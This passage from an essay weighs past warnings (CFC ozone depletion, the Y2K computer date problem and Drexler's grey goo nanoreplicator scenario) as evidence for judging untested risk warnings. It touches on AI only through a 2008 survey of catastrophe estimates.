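Molina and Rowland were therefore right about the cause, but wrong about the place, the speed and the mechanism. They and the modellers who followed them expected ozone to thin gradually over many decades, mostly high in the stratosphere. The largest loss came within about ten years, much lower down, over Antarctica. The slower loss also happened. *State of the Climate in 2025* (2026) shows that ozone at about 42 kilometres, where the cycle Molina and Rowland proposed is most effective, fell during the 1980s and 1990s and has since partly recovered.

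Average global ozone loss peaked at only about 5 percent, in the early 1990s. This is close to several of the Academy's estimates, but nobody can score them properly because they described the eventual loss if emissions continued, which they did not. The models had, however, left out a process that made the danger worse. Anyone who lowered the 1984 estimate further because earlier ones had turned out too high would have made it less accurate.

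### Industry's objections

CFC manufacturers disputed the theory for more than a decade. Their simplest objection was that nobody had observed any ozone loss. This was true until 1985, but it was weak evidence that CFCs were safe. Ozone varies naturally by several percent, enough to hide a small decline, and Molina and Rowland had explained why the damage would lag behind the emissions.

Manufacturers and their allies also argued that volcanoes and sea spray release far more chlorine than CFCs do. This is true, but nearly all of that chlorine is in forms that dissolve in water, so rain removes it before it reaches the stratosphere. Later measurements supported this explanation by showing that hydrogen fluoride increased in the stratosphere along with chlorine. CFCs produce hydrogen fluoride, which has almost no natural source at that height.

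The falling estimates gave the companies a better argument, since a predicted ozone loss of 2 percent is a weaker reason for expensive rules than one of 16 percent. Rowland told the Los Angeles Times that the industry "jumped all over those low numbers" to justify continued production. But the low estimates depended on the assumptions that emissions would not grow, which was doubtful, and that the models already included all the important reactions, which was false.

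The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers switched to other propellants without much trouble. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, and the search for substitutes slowed when the threat of further regulation receded. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful. It announced a phase-out in March 1988, days after an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over the populated northern latitudes.

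### The Montreal Protocol and the world without it

In March 1985, two months before the British team published, governments agreed on a general convention to protect the ozone layer. They adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set actual limits, on 16 September 1987. The research flights were still under way, so the negotiators had to act on the theory and on an ozone hole whose cause was in dispute.

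The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, which would not have stopped chlorine in the stratosphere from rising. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. The World Meteorological Organization notes in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that the treaty is one of the few that every country has ratified.

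In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world without such limits, in which production of CFCs and similar chemicals grew by 3 percent a year from 1974. Their model combined atmospheric chemistry with climate. In the simulation, the world had lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. The polar holes lasted all year. In the 2050s the tropical stratosphere became cold enough for ozone-destroying reactions like those over Antarctica, and almost all the ozone in its lower layers disappeared within about five years. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes.

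In 2015, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues found that without the Montreal Protocol, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40 percent larger by 2013, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the unusually cold spring of 2011. Arjan van Dijk and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the treaty would prevent about two million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030.

Nobody can observe the world these models describe, so their value as evidence of averted harm depends on their assumptions. The first is a guess about the economy. Growth of 3 percent a year is modest compared with the 8.7 percent a year at which fluorocarbon production grew in the United States from 1961 to 1971, but sales of spray cans fell after 1974 as customers turned against them. The second is that governments would have done nothing while two-thirds of the ozone disappeared, which is hard to believe. The 67 percent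 is a fair estimate of the harm if nobody had ever acted, which is the definition of averted harm used here. But it exaggerates what this treaty achieved, because without it there would probably have been a later one.

The chemistry is also less certain for 2065 than for 2013. The simulated atmosphere of 2065 contains far more chlorine than anyone has measured in the real one, and models extrapolated that far may omit an important process, as the models that missed the ozone hole did. The process they omitted made depletion worse, but another might not. The claims about recent years need much less extrapolation. Models that include the cloud reactions also reproduce the observed growth of the hole and its slow decline since chlorine began to fall, which is good evidence that they have the main causes right.

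We can check part of the counterfactual against conditions that occurred. According to NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 peak. Scientists have measured holes at both chlorine levels, so this estimate relies on comparisons with real years. It is much less dramatic than the collapse of the tropical ozone layer, but it is better evidence. Together with the earlier loss, it shows that some harm was averted, though nobody can be sure how much.

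### The ozone layer in 2026

Every four years, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme publish an ozone assessment written by hundreds of scientists. The executive summary of the new assessment is out, and the core report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). If policies stay the same, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 assessment. The concentration of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

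Individual years are a poor guide to this recovery. According to measurements in WMO (2026), the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. A year later, NOAA and NASA reported the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles during the peak season. Chlorine levels can hardly have changed in twelve months, so the weather must account for nearly all of this difference. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, attributes the large area to an unusually strong and persistent polar vortex. It adds that ozone within the hole was less depleted than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

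The more serious problem is that the treaty exempts CFCs and related chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. Negotiators expected this use to shrink and only about 0.5 percent of the material to leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes an April study which found that this use instead rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 percent of the material leaks. If that continues, recovery in the middle latitudes could be delayed by about seven years, with a range of six to eleven.

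### Was it ever a pure argument?

Arguably, this case does not belong with the others, because Molina and Rowland started from measured gases and measured reaction rates, and other scientists could test the remaining steps quickly. In 1975, instruments on balloons found CFCs in the stratosphere, at concentrations that fell with height much as the theory predicted. In 1976, James Anderson's group detected chlorine monoxide. By the time the American ban on CFC spray cans took effect, the main evidence still missing was an observed loss of ozone.

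The warning still counts as argument-based, because nobody had observed the harm in 1974, and nobody would for another eleven years. But the objection is right that scientists could check almost every link in the argument without waiting for the ozone to disappear, much as biologists could feed weakened bacteria to volunteers without risking an epidemic. Molina and Rowland's success is therefore good evidence for taking warnings seriously when their links can be tested in advance, but only weak evidence about warnings whose links can't be.

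Even in this case, the tests confirmed the links that Molina and Rowland had described but missed the one they had left out, a reaction that takes place on cloud particles in the Antarctic winter. Balloon flights over Texas could not have detected it. The omission came to light only through a long series of routine measurements at Halley Bay, which the British had begun in the 1950s for reasons unrelated to CFCs.

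The case counts twice in the scoring used here, once for the thinning of the ozone layer, which is harm that occurred, and once for the much larger loss that was averted. It would clearly be a mistake to list the warning as a failed prophecy just because the ozone layer is still there. But how much one correct warning should reduce the discount applied to early warnings depends on how many others are in the count.

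## The year 2000 problem: comparing those who prepared with those who did not

Programmers warned that many computers would mishandle dates after 31 December 1999, a fault known as the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Some forecasters predicted a deep recession or worse. Very little went wrong, but people still disagree about how much credit the repairs deserve, so both sides of the argument about AI can cite the case. Some countries and organisations spent heavily on prevention and others did very little, which allows a rough comparison. The CFC case doesn't allow one, because nobody can observe an Earth on which factories kept making CFCs.

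### What happens when 99 becomes 00

From the 1950s, programmers saved scarce storage space by recording years with two digits, so 1998 became 98. Most assumed their programs would be out of use by 2000, but businesses kept adding to old code instead of replacing it.

Suppose a bank lent $1,000 in January 1997 at 5 percent simple interest a year. In January 1999 its program subtracts 97 from 99, gets two years, and calculates $100 in interest. In January 2000 the interest should be $150, but the program subtracts 97 from 00, gets minus 97 years, and calculates minus $4,850, as if the bank owed the customer that amount. If the program ignores the minus sign, it charges the customer $4,850.

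A program that stores years as two digits calculates that someone born in 1935 is 64 in 1999 and minus 35 in 2000, so it might stop paying that person's pension. In 1999, it would also treat a credit card that expires in 00 as already expired. The Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni reported in *New Era Recession?* (1997) that American Express was already shortening the life of its cards because other companies' card readers could not handle the year 2000.

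Programmers could correct the fault by storing years as four digits or by "windowing", which keeps two digits but makes the program read numbers below a cut-off, such as 30, as years in the 2000s. Either repair was usually simple. According to a Commerce Department study, *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), most of the cost came from finding the dates and testing the corrected programs. The Union Pacific railway had 12 million lines of code to convert and expected the job to take 200,000 hours.

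Embedded chips, the small processors built into equipment such as pumps and traffic lights, were harder to check. Many measured elapsed time by subtracting one clock reading from another. If a pump was running at midnight, its controller might calculate an enormous or negative interval, but a pump that was off at midnight would work normally because both readings would have the year 00.

### From wrong dates to economic collapse

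Many unrepaired programs were certain to make mistakes, because subtracting two-digit years gives the wrong answer when the dates fall on either side of 2000. An engineer could confirm this on a particular machine by setting the clock forward.

The prediction of a catastrophe also assumed that the mistakes would stop many important systems at about the same time, and for longer than stocks and backups would last. Yardeni expected most businesses to fix their computers in time, but thought that a few failures among important suppliers could cause other companies to fail in turn. His main concern later became a disruption of the world's oil supply.

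Brown and Campbell accepted that a failure in one place could cause trouble elsewhere. If a credit-checking centre went down, shops might have to refuse working cards. But they noted that a date error does not spread from machine to machine like a virus, and that customers could pay in other ways. Oil companies also held large stocks. The errors would not all come at midnight either, because some programs had started months earlier to handle dates in 2000, and others would not do so until later that year.

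Embedded chips were the main reason to fear sudden, widespread failure. The New York Review of Books put the number in use at about 50 billion. According to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, projections from late 1998 and early 1999 were that 2 to 3 percent of chips would fail, or at least a billion. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to a rate of 0.001 percent, which meant the earlier projections were at least 2,000 times too high. At that rate about 500,000 chips would fail, most of them presumably in unimportant devices.

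In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) gives a reason to doubt the warnings about chips from the start. A chip loses the date when someone changes its battery, so equipment that needed the right date would have been failing for years. Chips could still miscalculate elapsed time, whatever date they started from. But chips with arbitrary dates would reach 00 at different times, and Brown and Campbell thought that switching the equipment off and on again would often fix the problem.

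### The forecasts and how they changed

In July 1997 Yardeni put the chance of a recession in 2000 at 30 percent or more. By May 1998, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Y2K Stimulus*, he was forecasting a 3.7 percent fall in American output and warning that shares could lose $1 trillion. American Banker's *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug* gives the same losses for the oil crisis of the 1970s, so he seems to have estimated the damage by analogy with that crisis.

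That July he raised the probability of a recession to 70 percent, as reported in American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause*, and said output could fall by 5 percent over one to two years. He thought repairs were going too slowly and complained that regulators and foreign governments had almost no information about progress. Such a lack of information should have left him uncertain rather than so much more confident of a recession.

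Other warnings were vaguer or more extreme. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, concluded in 1998 that significant short-term economic damage was likely, though it stressed the uncertainty. In March 1998 Ed Yourdon, a well-known writer on software, predicted that New York, Chicago and other cities would resemble Beirut and that the American government would fall. Yourdon softened his position in October 1999, according to the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who collected these statements and expected only mild disruption himself.

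By late 1999 most official and professional opinion was fairly calm. In February the Senate committee had said it could not predict what would happen because the data "simply does not exist". In May, 37 economists surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia expected, on average, that Y2K would add 0.3 percent to output in 1999, as companies built up stocks, and subtract the same amount in 2000. In August the consultancy Gartner, after years of raising the alarm, said the public would probably notice little. In November Brown and Campbell published a study predicting no more than a "transient" effect on American growth.

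The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* quotes internal advice from Australia's Treasury that the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence. Governments were more worried about other countries than about their own. In September 1999 the US Senate committee still thought that some leading trading partners would probably suffer significant disruption, but they did not.

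Yardeni kept predicting a Y2K recession longer than other economists did. At the start of January 2000, only one other economist in a Wall Street Journal survey forecast a contraction, and that forecast was based on a fall in share prices, according to Investment Executive's *Economists are euphoric about prospects for 2000*. On 3 January Yardeni told a conference call that a recession looked unlikely. IndustryWeek's *Economist Yardeni Concedes Y2K-Related Recession Unlikely* quotes him as saying that, if the next few days went smoothly, "I'll say I was wrong".

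No recession came in 2000. A forecaster who had put the chance at 5 percent would have done better than Yardeni's 70 percent by a likelihood ratio of about three to one (0.95 divided by 0.30), and better than his original 30 percent by only about 1.4 to one. One missed forecast can't settle whether he was well calibrated, but he more than doubled his estimate when he should have lowered it. The repairs don't fully excuse his forecast, because he was predicting what would happen after companies had made whatever repairs they managed.

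### What it cost and what broke

Brown and Campbell estimated American spending at about $100 billion from 1995 to 2001, or $365 per person, but were confident only that it was between $50 billion and $150 billion. Companies found it hard to separate Y2K work from upgrades they would have made anyway. Worldwide estimates are even weaker. In its final report, the Senate committee attributed the often-repeated figure of $500 billion to a Newsweek journalist, while the research firm IDC estimated $320 billion. The official Australian figure was A$12 billion, which Quiggin suspects is too high because the federal government's programme cost only about A$600 million.

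The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reports that departments checked more than 300,000 critical systems. The Ministry of Defence identified over 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical, and reported that 35 percent needed fixing and 18 percent needed major work. It spent about £150 million. The tax authority spent £30 million and estimated that a failure of its collection systems could have cost up to ten times as much. If the loss would have been ten times the spending, the work was worthwhile as long as the chance of failure without it was above 10 percent. A department justifying its own budget may exaggerate the loss, but a 10 percent chance seems plausible for a national tax system.

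The Senate committee's final report lists hundreds of failures. The committee gathered them from news services and other sources without verifying each one or confirming that Y2K was the cause. In the United States, a ground station for spy satellites failed, $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. Courts in Naples and Venice lost the use of automated systems. English registrars' computers dated new births to 1900. The most serious entries include a nuclear plant in Ukraine that lost 45 percent of its output, a boiler failure that left 8,900 people in Russia's far east without heat, and power failures that cascaded through transmission lines in Pakistan. The committee nevertheless judged that no failure anywhere had caused serious disruption.

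Some of the damage came from the repairs. New software filled the government pages of the Milwaukee telephone directory with errors, and 20,000 households in a Florida county received their water bills a month late. A chain of 38 clothing shops blamed its bankruptcy partly on unexpected Y2K costs.

The official reviews were thin. Australia's was 17 pages long and, according to Quiggin, contained no attempt to compare costs with benefits. The British and American reviews were written by people who had run the programmes or campaigned for them, and who declared the effort a success.

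### Countries and firms that did little

Quiggin argues that most of the money spent on preparation was wasted, based mainly on what happened where people had done little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. Its head estimated later that year that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Taskforce 2000, a British group, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments withdrew some of their embassy staff from countries they considered unprepared. Yet Italy entered 2000 with no serious trouble. Small businesses and schools that had not prepared also reopened with few problems.

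If the repairs had prevented a collapse, the unprepared countries and organisations should have suffered badly. They did not, which supports Quiggin's view that the danger was always modest, unless something else protected them.

He adds that there were signs of this before the date. Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, as organisations began their 2000 financial years, and about twice as many in 2000. Yet no critical system was reported to have failed in 1999. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Brown and Campbell pointed out, the early errors tended to affect forecasting and scheduling programs, which an organisation can manage without for a while. Most systems that control equipment in real time would not be tested until midnight on 31 December.

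Quiggin recommends "fix on failure", which means repairing systems only after they break. He makes an exception for the few critical systems that must run without interruption, and he accepts that repairs made in advance prevented some relatively minor problems. He had already argued his case in the Australian press in 1999, so his view was not formed in hindsight.

Quiggin argues that many organisations overspent because a manager who argued for waiting would get little credit for saving money and all the blame for a breakdown. American and British-style liability law made this worse, because a jury would have little sympathy for a company that ignored a famous risk. Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University describes the same pressure on the manager of a large British Y2K project, who expected only small effects but kept quiet because the project needed the support of senior executives.

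### Why the unprepared may have escaped

One reply is that other people's repairs protected those who did not prepare. Software makers sent corrected versions to all their customers, multinational companies fixed their foreign plants, and latecomers could use tools and advice that the Americans had already developed. The Senate committee's list of failures contains some evidence for this. Shops that had not installed a free update to their CyberCash software charged customers twice, and a small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an update was locked out of its accounts. Those who installed such updates were prepared without spending much.

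Quiggin answers that free updates can't explain Italy's escape if engineers needed to check vast numbers of individual devices, as the advocates of repair had said. He also asks why Australia could not have relied on other countries' work too. His first point is fair for embedded chips and for software that an organisation had written itself, but not for the standard packages that most small firms and schools used. His second is a good criticism of Australian policy, but not every country could have relied on others, since somebody had to write the updates.

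Another reply is that less prepared countries had fewer linked systems that could fail. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, made this argument in an interview reproduced in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). It is plausible for very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that countries relying on the oldest machines should have had the most trouble. He is probably right about Italy, although the Senate committee thought American systems were more interconnected than most.

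Defenders of the spending also say that organisations repaired faults quickly once they saw them. Many had extra staff on duty on the night of the date change or switched to working manually. The American government's Y2K council observed that most small businesses had fixed their problems before anyone noticed. As Quiggin says, this is how fix on failure is meant to work, so for ordinary systems the defenders' point supports his case.

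It is also unclear how little the countries described as unprepared had done. The Australian Treasury could not understand why analysts rated Germany and Japan as high risks. The Senate committee thought that observers had underestimated the work done in the last two months of 1999. Italy repaired some of its critical systems, which is close to what Quiggin recommends. Its experience suggests that a late, limited effort was enough there, but it can't show that Italy could have safely done nothing.

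The comparison also does not show what would have happened if everyone had waited. An Italian firm whose computer failed on 3 January could call on programmers who had finished their other work and already knew the fault. Brown and Campbell warned that many simultaneous failures could overwhelm the people able to repair them. Italy's experience is therefore good evidence of what extra repairs in one more country would have achieved, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened if no country had made repairs.

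### What evidence would decide it

The most useful evidence would have come from comparing hospitals or banks, for example, of similar size and with similar software, some of which had repaired everything and others only their critical systems. Researchers could have compared the number of failures, how long each one lasted, and what it cost. They could also have kept unrepaired copies of important programs and run them with the clock set to 2000 to see which faults stopped a system and which only printed the wrong date. They would have needed to separate the cost of Y2K repairs from that of ordinary upgrades.

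In Britain, which had prepared heavily, about 5 percent of private firms reported computer failures, while more than 15 percent of small businesses in France had malfunctions. These figures cover different kinds of firm and both come from the Senate committee's unverified list, so they are at most weak evidence that preparation prevented many errors and that the remaining errors were tolerable with or without it. Organisations also had little reason to report faults. The committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Australia, had reported no incidents to the international monitoring centre, although reliable news services had reported some.

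The offices that could have collected better data closed within months. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin found in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that there was still almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the question.

### Separate verdicts on the fault and the collapse

The warning that computers would mishandle dates was correct. Some harm occurred, and the repairs prevented much more, since unrepaired tax, payroll and banking programs would have kept producing wrong results until someone fixed them. Preventing that harm may not have required spending on the scale of $100 billion, and Quiggin is probably right that many organisations could have waited.

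The forecasts of collapse have little support. Yardeni predicted a recession and Yourdon predicted ruined cities, but neither happened. Quiggin quotes Koskinen's claim that the world as we knew it would have ended if nobody had done any work beyond what was complete by early 1998. That claim has not been tested directly, but the low failure rate of embedded chips and the easy recovery of firms that had done little are both evidence against it.

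Y2K was unusually easy to prepare for. Programmers understood the fault completely, knew the date on which most of it would appear, and could repair it one machine at a time. By contrast, Molina and Rowland could not say in 1974 how much ozone would disappear or when, and nobody could remove the CFCs already in the air. Even with Y2K, the certainty applied only to individual programs. An engineer could test one computer by setting its clock forward to 2000, but nobody could test the whole economy that way, so forecasts of cascading failures still rested on argument when the date arrived.

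## Self-replicating nanomachines: a warning that has not been tested

K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) warned about machines that no one has yet built, so its warning, unlike those about Y2K, has not been tested. Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed "assemblers", robots smaller than a living cell that would build things by fitting molecules together. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build copies of itself. Drexler hoped that such machines would end poverty and disease, but he also warned that some might escape and feed on living things. Tough artificial "bacteria", he wrote, could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". His readers came to call this the grey goo problem.

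### Why copying is fast

Drexler's example, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) reprint in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, starts with one replicator of a billion atoms in a bottle of suitable chemicals. The replicator places a million atoms per second, so it finishes a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours, but each copy also makes copies. The number of replicators therefore doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches 2³⁶, or about 68 billion, after ten hours.

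If the atoms are mostly carbon, the first machine weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. The machines would together weigh a tonne after their number had doubled 66 times, which takes about 18 hours. All living things together contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon, and the machines would use it up after 40 more doublings, or 11 hours. Three hours before the carbon ran out, they would have used about a thousandth of it.

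The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the machines never run short of raw materials or energy and never slow down. The fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, and they have not consumed the biosphere, because each kind can digest only certain things and grows only in certain conditions. Drexler feared that an engineered machine might not have these limits.

### Energy, materials and heat

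Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first systematic attempt to quantify the danger in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He used "ecophagy" to mean the eating of the ecosystem. He assumed a smaller and faster machine than Drexler's, with 70 million atoms and a copying time of 100 seconds. With nothing to slow them, such machines could consume the biosphere in about two hours if every new part started work at once, or about three if each machine had to be complete before starting.

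Freitas then looked for things that would slow the machines. Rock contains too little energy to run them, so they would have to consume living things, which supply both carbon and fuel. The designs engineers had sketched also needed other elements, of which sulphur was the scarcest. Waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a better design might need less sulphur.

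The speed of spread would also depend on the number of release sites. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would take about a month to spread around the world from one place, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced sites. Machines that escaped from a single laboratory by accident would therefore spread much more slowly than machines released at many sites in a planned attack.

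The tightest limit was heat. Drexler had estimated that building a kilogram of machinery would typically release about 100 megajoules (MJ), and Freitas adopted that figure. The Earth can shed extra heat only by getting warmer, so faster copying means a hotter planet. He calculated the shortest possible time for the last doubling, in which the machines consume the second half of the biosphere:

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

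E is the heat released in that doubling, R is the Earth's radius and T is its surface temperature. S is the power of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, σ is a physical constant, and ε measures how well the surface radiates. The denominator is the rate at which the Earth can get rid of the machines' heat.

| Rise in average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kilogram | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ per kilogram |
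|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | About 20 months | About 14 hours |
| 19 °C | About 4 months | About 3 hours |
| 92 °C, when water boils | About 12 days | About 17 minutes |

Freitas drew his main conclusion from the top row. Machines slow enough to warm the Earth by only 4 °C would need about 20 months, and faster ones would be detectable sooner from their heat.

But the 20 months depend on the figure of 100 MJ. Drexler had also argued that 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory, and at that efficiency heat gives very little protection. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it, and even after a very long evolution plants still use about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon they capture, so he was probably right to think 100 MJ more realistic. Still, he based his headline result on a likely value that a more efficient design could beat, whereas the physicists who studied the ignition of the atmosphere chose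 pessimistic values wherever they were unsure.

He concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario he examined early enough for a defence, though the time available was sometimes short. In one scenario, machines built from air and powered by sunlight would cover the whole sky about three and a half hours after they had covered 1 percent of it. His remedy was a fleet of other nanorobots, launched from a million sites, that would drag an extremely fine net down through the entire atmosphere. These robots don't exist either, so the case for defence assumes that the defenders have technology as good as the attackers' and have already deployed it.

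Freitas recommended research on defences, infrared satellites to look for unexplained hot spots, and an international moratorium on artificial replicators that can forage for themselves. He also thought that a machine able to eat the whole biosphere was very unlikely to arise by accident, because designing one would take a long, deliberate effort.

### How the fear spread

Freitas was responding to an essay in the April 2000 issue of Wired. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Bill Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology because he was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. In 2003, according to Physics World, remarks by the Prince of Wales led to banner headlines in Britain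 about nanorobots turning the planet into grey goo.

Far more people knew of the warning than in 1986, but there was little new evidence about the danger. The main addition was Freitas's calculations, which were more reassuring than the headlines.

### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering hollow carbon molecules, thought assemblers were impossible. The subheading of his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, gave "never" as the answer to how soon such robots would appear. He argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, but that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release what they held.

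Drexler replied in an open letter, which Chemical & Engineering News printed in December 2003 with three more letters between the two men. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would hold reactive molecules in the right position and let them react, much as enzymes do in a cell.

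Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. He argued that a machine that needed water would have the weaknesses of a living thing, while one that didn't would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler then described a factory with tiny conveyors and positioning devices but no solvent, in which holding molecules in place would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley still thought that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that this method might reliably make very few products.

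Smalley's argument about fingers was the weaker of his objections. Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* describes him in the early 1990s as an admirer of Drexler who wanted to use two thin carbon tubes as "nanofingers" to pick things up, like chopsticks. His objection seems to fit that idea better than it fits Drexler's. His argument about chemistry was much stronger, because Drexler had calculations but no working example. Researchers at IBM had dragged 35 xenon atoms across a surface to spell the company's name in 1989, but that is far simpler than building a machine. Still, Smalley had not proved such machines impossible, since his "very short list" was an expert's guess about reactions that hardly anyone had tried.

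Even if Smalley was right, he had not ruled out every dangerous replicator. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that his two "finger" objections apply to a way of building things, not to self-replication itself. Cells copy themselves in water, and a replicator doesn't have to make steel to do harm. His argument therefore leaves open the possibility of a dangerous living replicator, such as the mirror bacteria that some biologists now worry about.

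Smalley was a leading advocate of public funding for nanotechnology and believed that talk of its dangers threatened public support. Drexler's reputation depended on assemblers being possible. As with the collider physicists, these interests are a reason to check both men's arguments but not to reject them.

### Factories that cannot run wild

In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported to the British government after a year-long study. According to The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* (2004), they thought a grey goo apocalypse was unlikely. They were more concerned about nanoparticles, extremely small particles that manufacturers could already make, and wanted the law to treat them as new chemicals that had to pass safety tests. Nanoparticles were a sensible priority because, unlike assemblers, they could be tested, but this did not show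 that assemblers would be safe.

A month earlier, Drexler had played down the danger in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper he published in the journal Nanotechnology with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. According to the press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), they argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines and can be inherently safe. Drexler had already told Smalley that his factories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Such a factory could still make parts for another factory, so production could grow exponentially. But each factory would be a fixed machine that depends on its owners for materials and power, so it could not run in the wild.

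This weakens the original warning considerably. In 1986 a free-living replicator looked like a natural step towards useful nanotechnology, so an accident with one seemed a real possibility. If manufacturers never need one, it will probably not exist unless somebody sets out to make it. But according to the same press release, the laws of physics allow runaway replicators, so the paper did little to answer the fear of deliberate misuse.

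### A number with a date

Hardly anyone had put a probability on any of this. An exception is *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an informal survey in which people attending the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford in July 2008 gave their "best guess at the chance" of various disasters before 2100. The table gives the median answers for nanotechnology and, for comparison, AI.

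| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| The single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The participants rated nanotechnology weapons as likely as AI to cause extinction, and more likely than nuclear war, which they put at 1 percent. They thought nanotechnology accidents, which would include grey goo escaping from a laboratory, were a tenth as likely as the weapons to end humanity. A replicator released on purpose would presumably count as a weapon.

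Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They did not say how many people answered. They also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the true medians could be lower. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also likely to worry about them more than other experts do.

Each estimate also combines a guess about whether anyone will build the technology by 2100 with a guess about what would happen if they did. An estimate of 5 percent could come from a 50 percent chance that nanotechnology weapons are built and a 10 percent chance that they then cause extinction. It could also come from certainty that the weapons will be built and a 5 percent chance that they kill everyone. Slow progress since 2008 is a reason to lower the first guess but has no bearing on the second.

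No one can score the survey's estimates yet either. Even if the 25 percent risk of a million deaths were spread evenly over the 92 years to 2100, only about 5 of those 25 percentage points would fall before 2026. Nearly everyone, including those who gave the higher number, would therefore have expected no such disaster so far.

### What can be scored so far

Nobody had built anything like Drexler's assembler by late 2026, and no laboratory is known to be working on one that could feed itself outdoors. The closest existing devices need constant help from researchers to copy themselves. In 2023 a team at New York University reported a robot made of folded DNA, about 100 nanometres across, that could assemble copies of itself, but only from DNA parts the researchers had prepared and while they controlled each step with heat and ultraviolet light.

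The grey goo warning is therefore untested. Drexler described what might happen if people built free-living replicators. Nobody has built them, so the survival of the biosphere is not evidence for or against his warning. Calling it a false alarm assumes that such replicators would not have destroyed the biosphere.

It would be just as premature to say that the warning averted harm, though there is a weak case that it did. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says that Smalley attacked assemblers because he feared that Joy's essay would endanger government funding. Drexler complained in 2003 that the belief that assemblers were impossible had held back American research. If both claims are true, the warning may have helped delay the machine it was about. But both come from one side of the dispute, and the chemistry may have been too hard anyway.

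Forecasts of when the technology would arrive are easier to judge. In June 1992 Drexler told a US Senate subcommittee that 15 years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications. None existed by 2007. He disliked making such predictions and gave no probability, so the miss is mild. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was bolder, predicting in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003) that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty and disease. The decade has three years left, but the forecast looks very likely to fail. Smalley's forecast of "never" has held up for 25 years, though no amount of waiting can prove it right.

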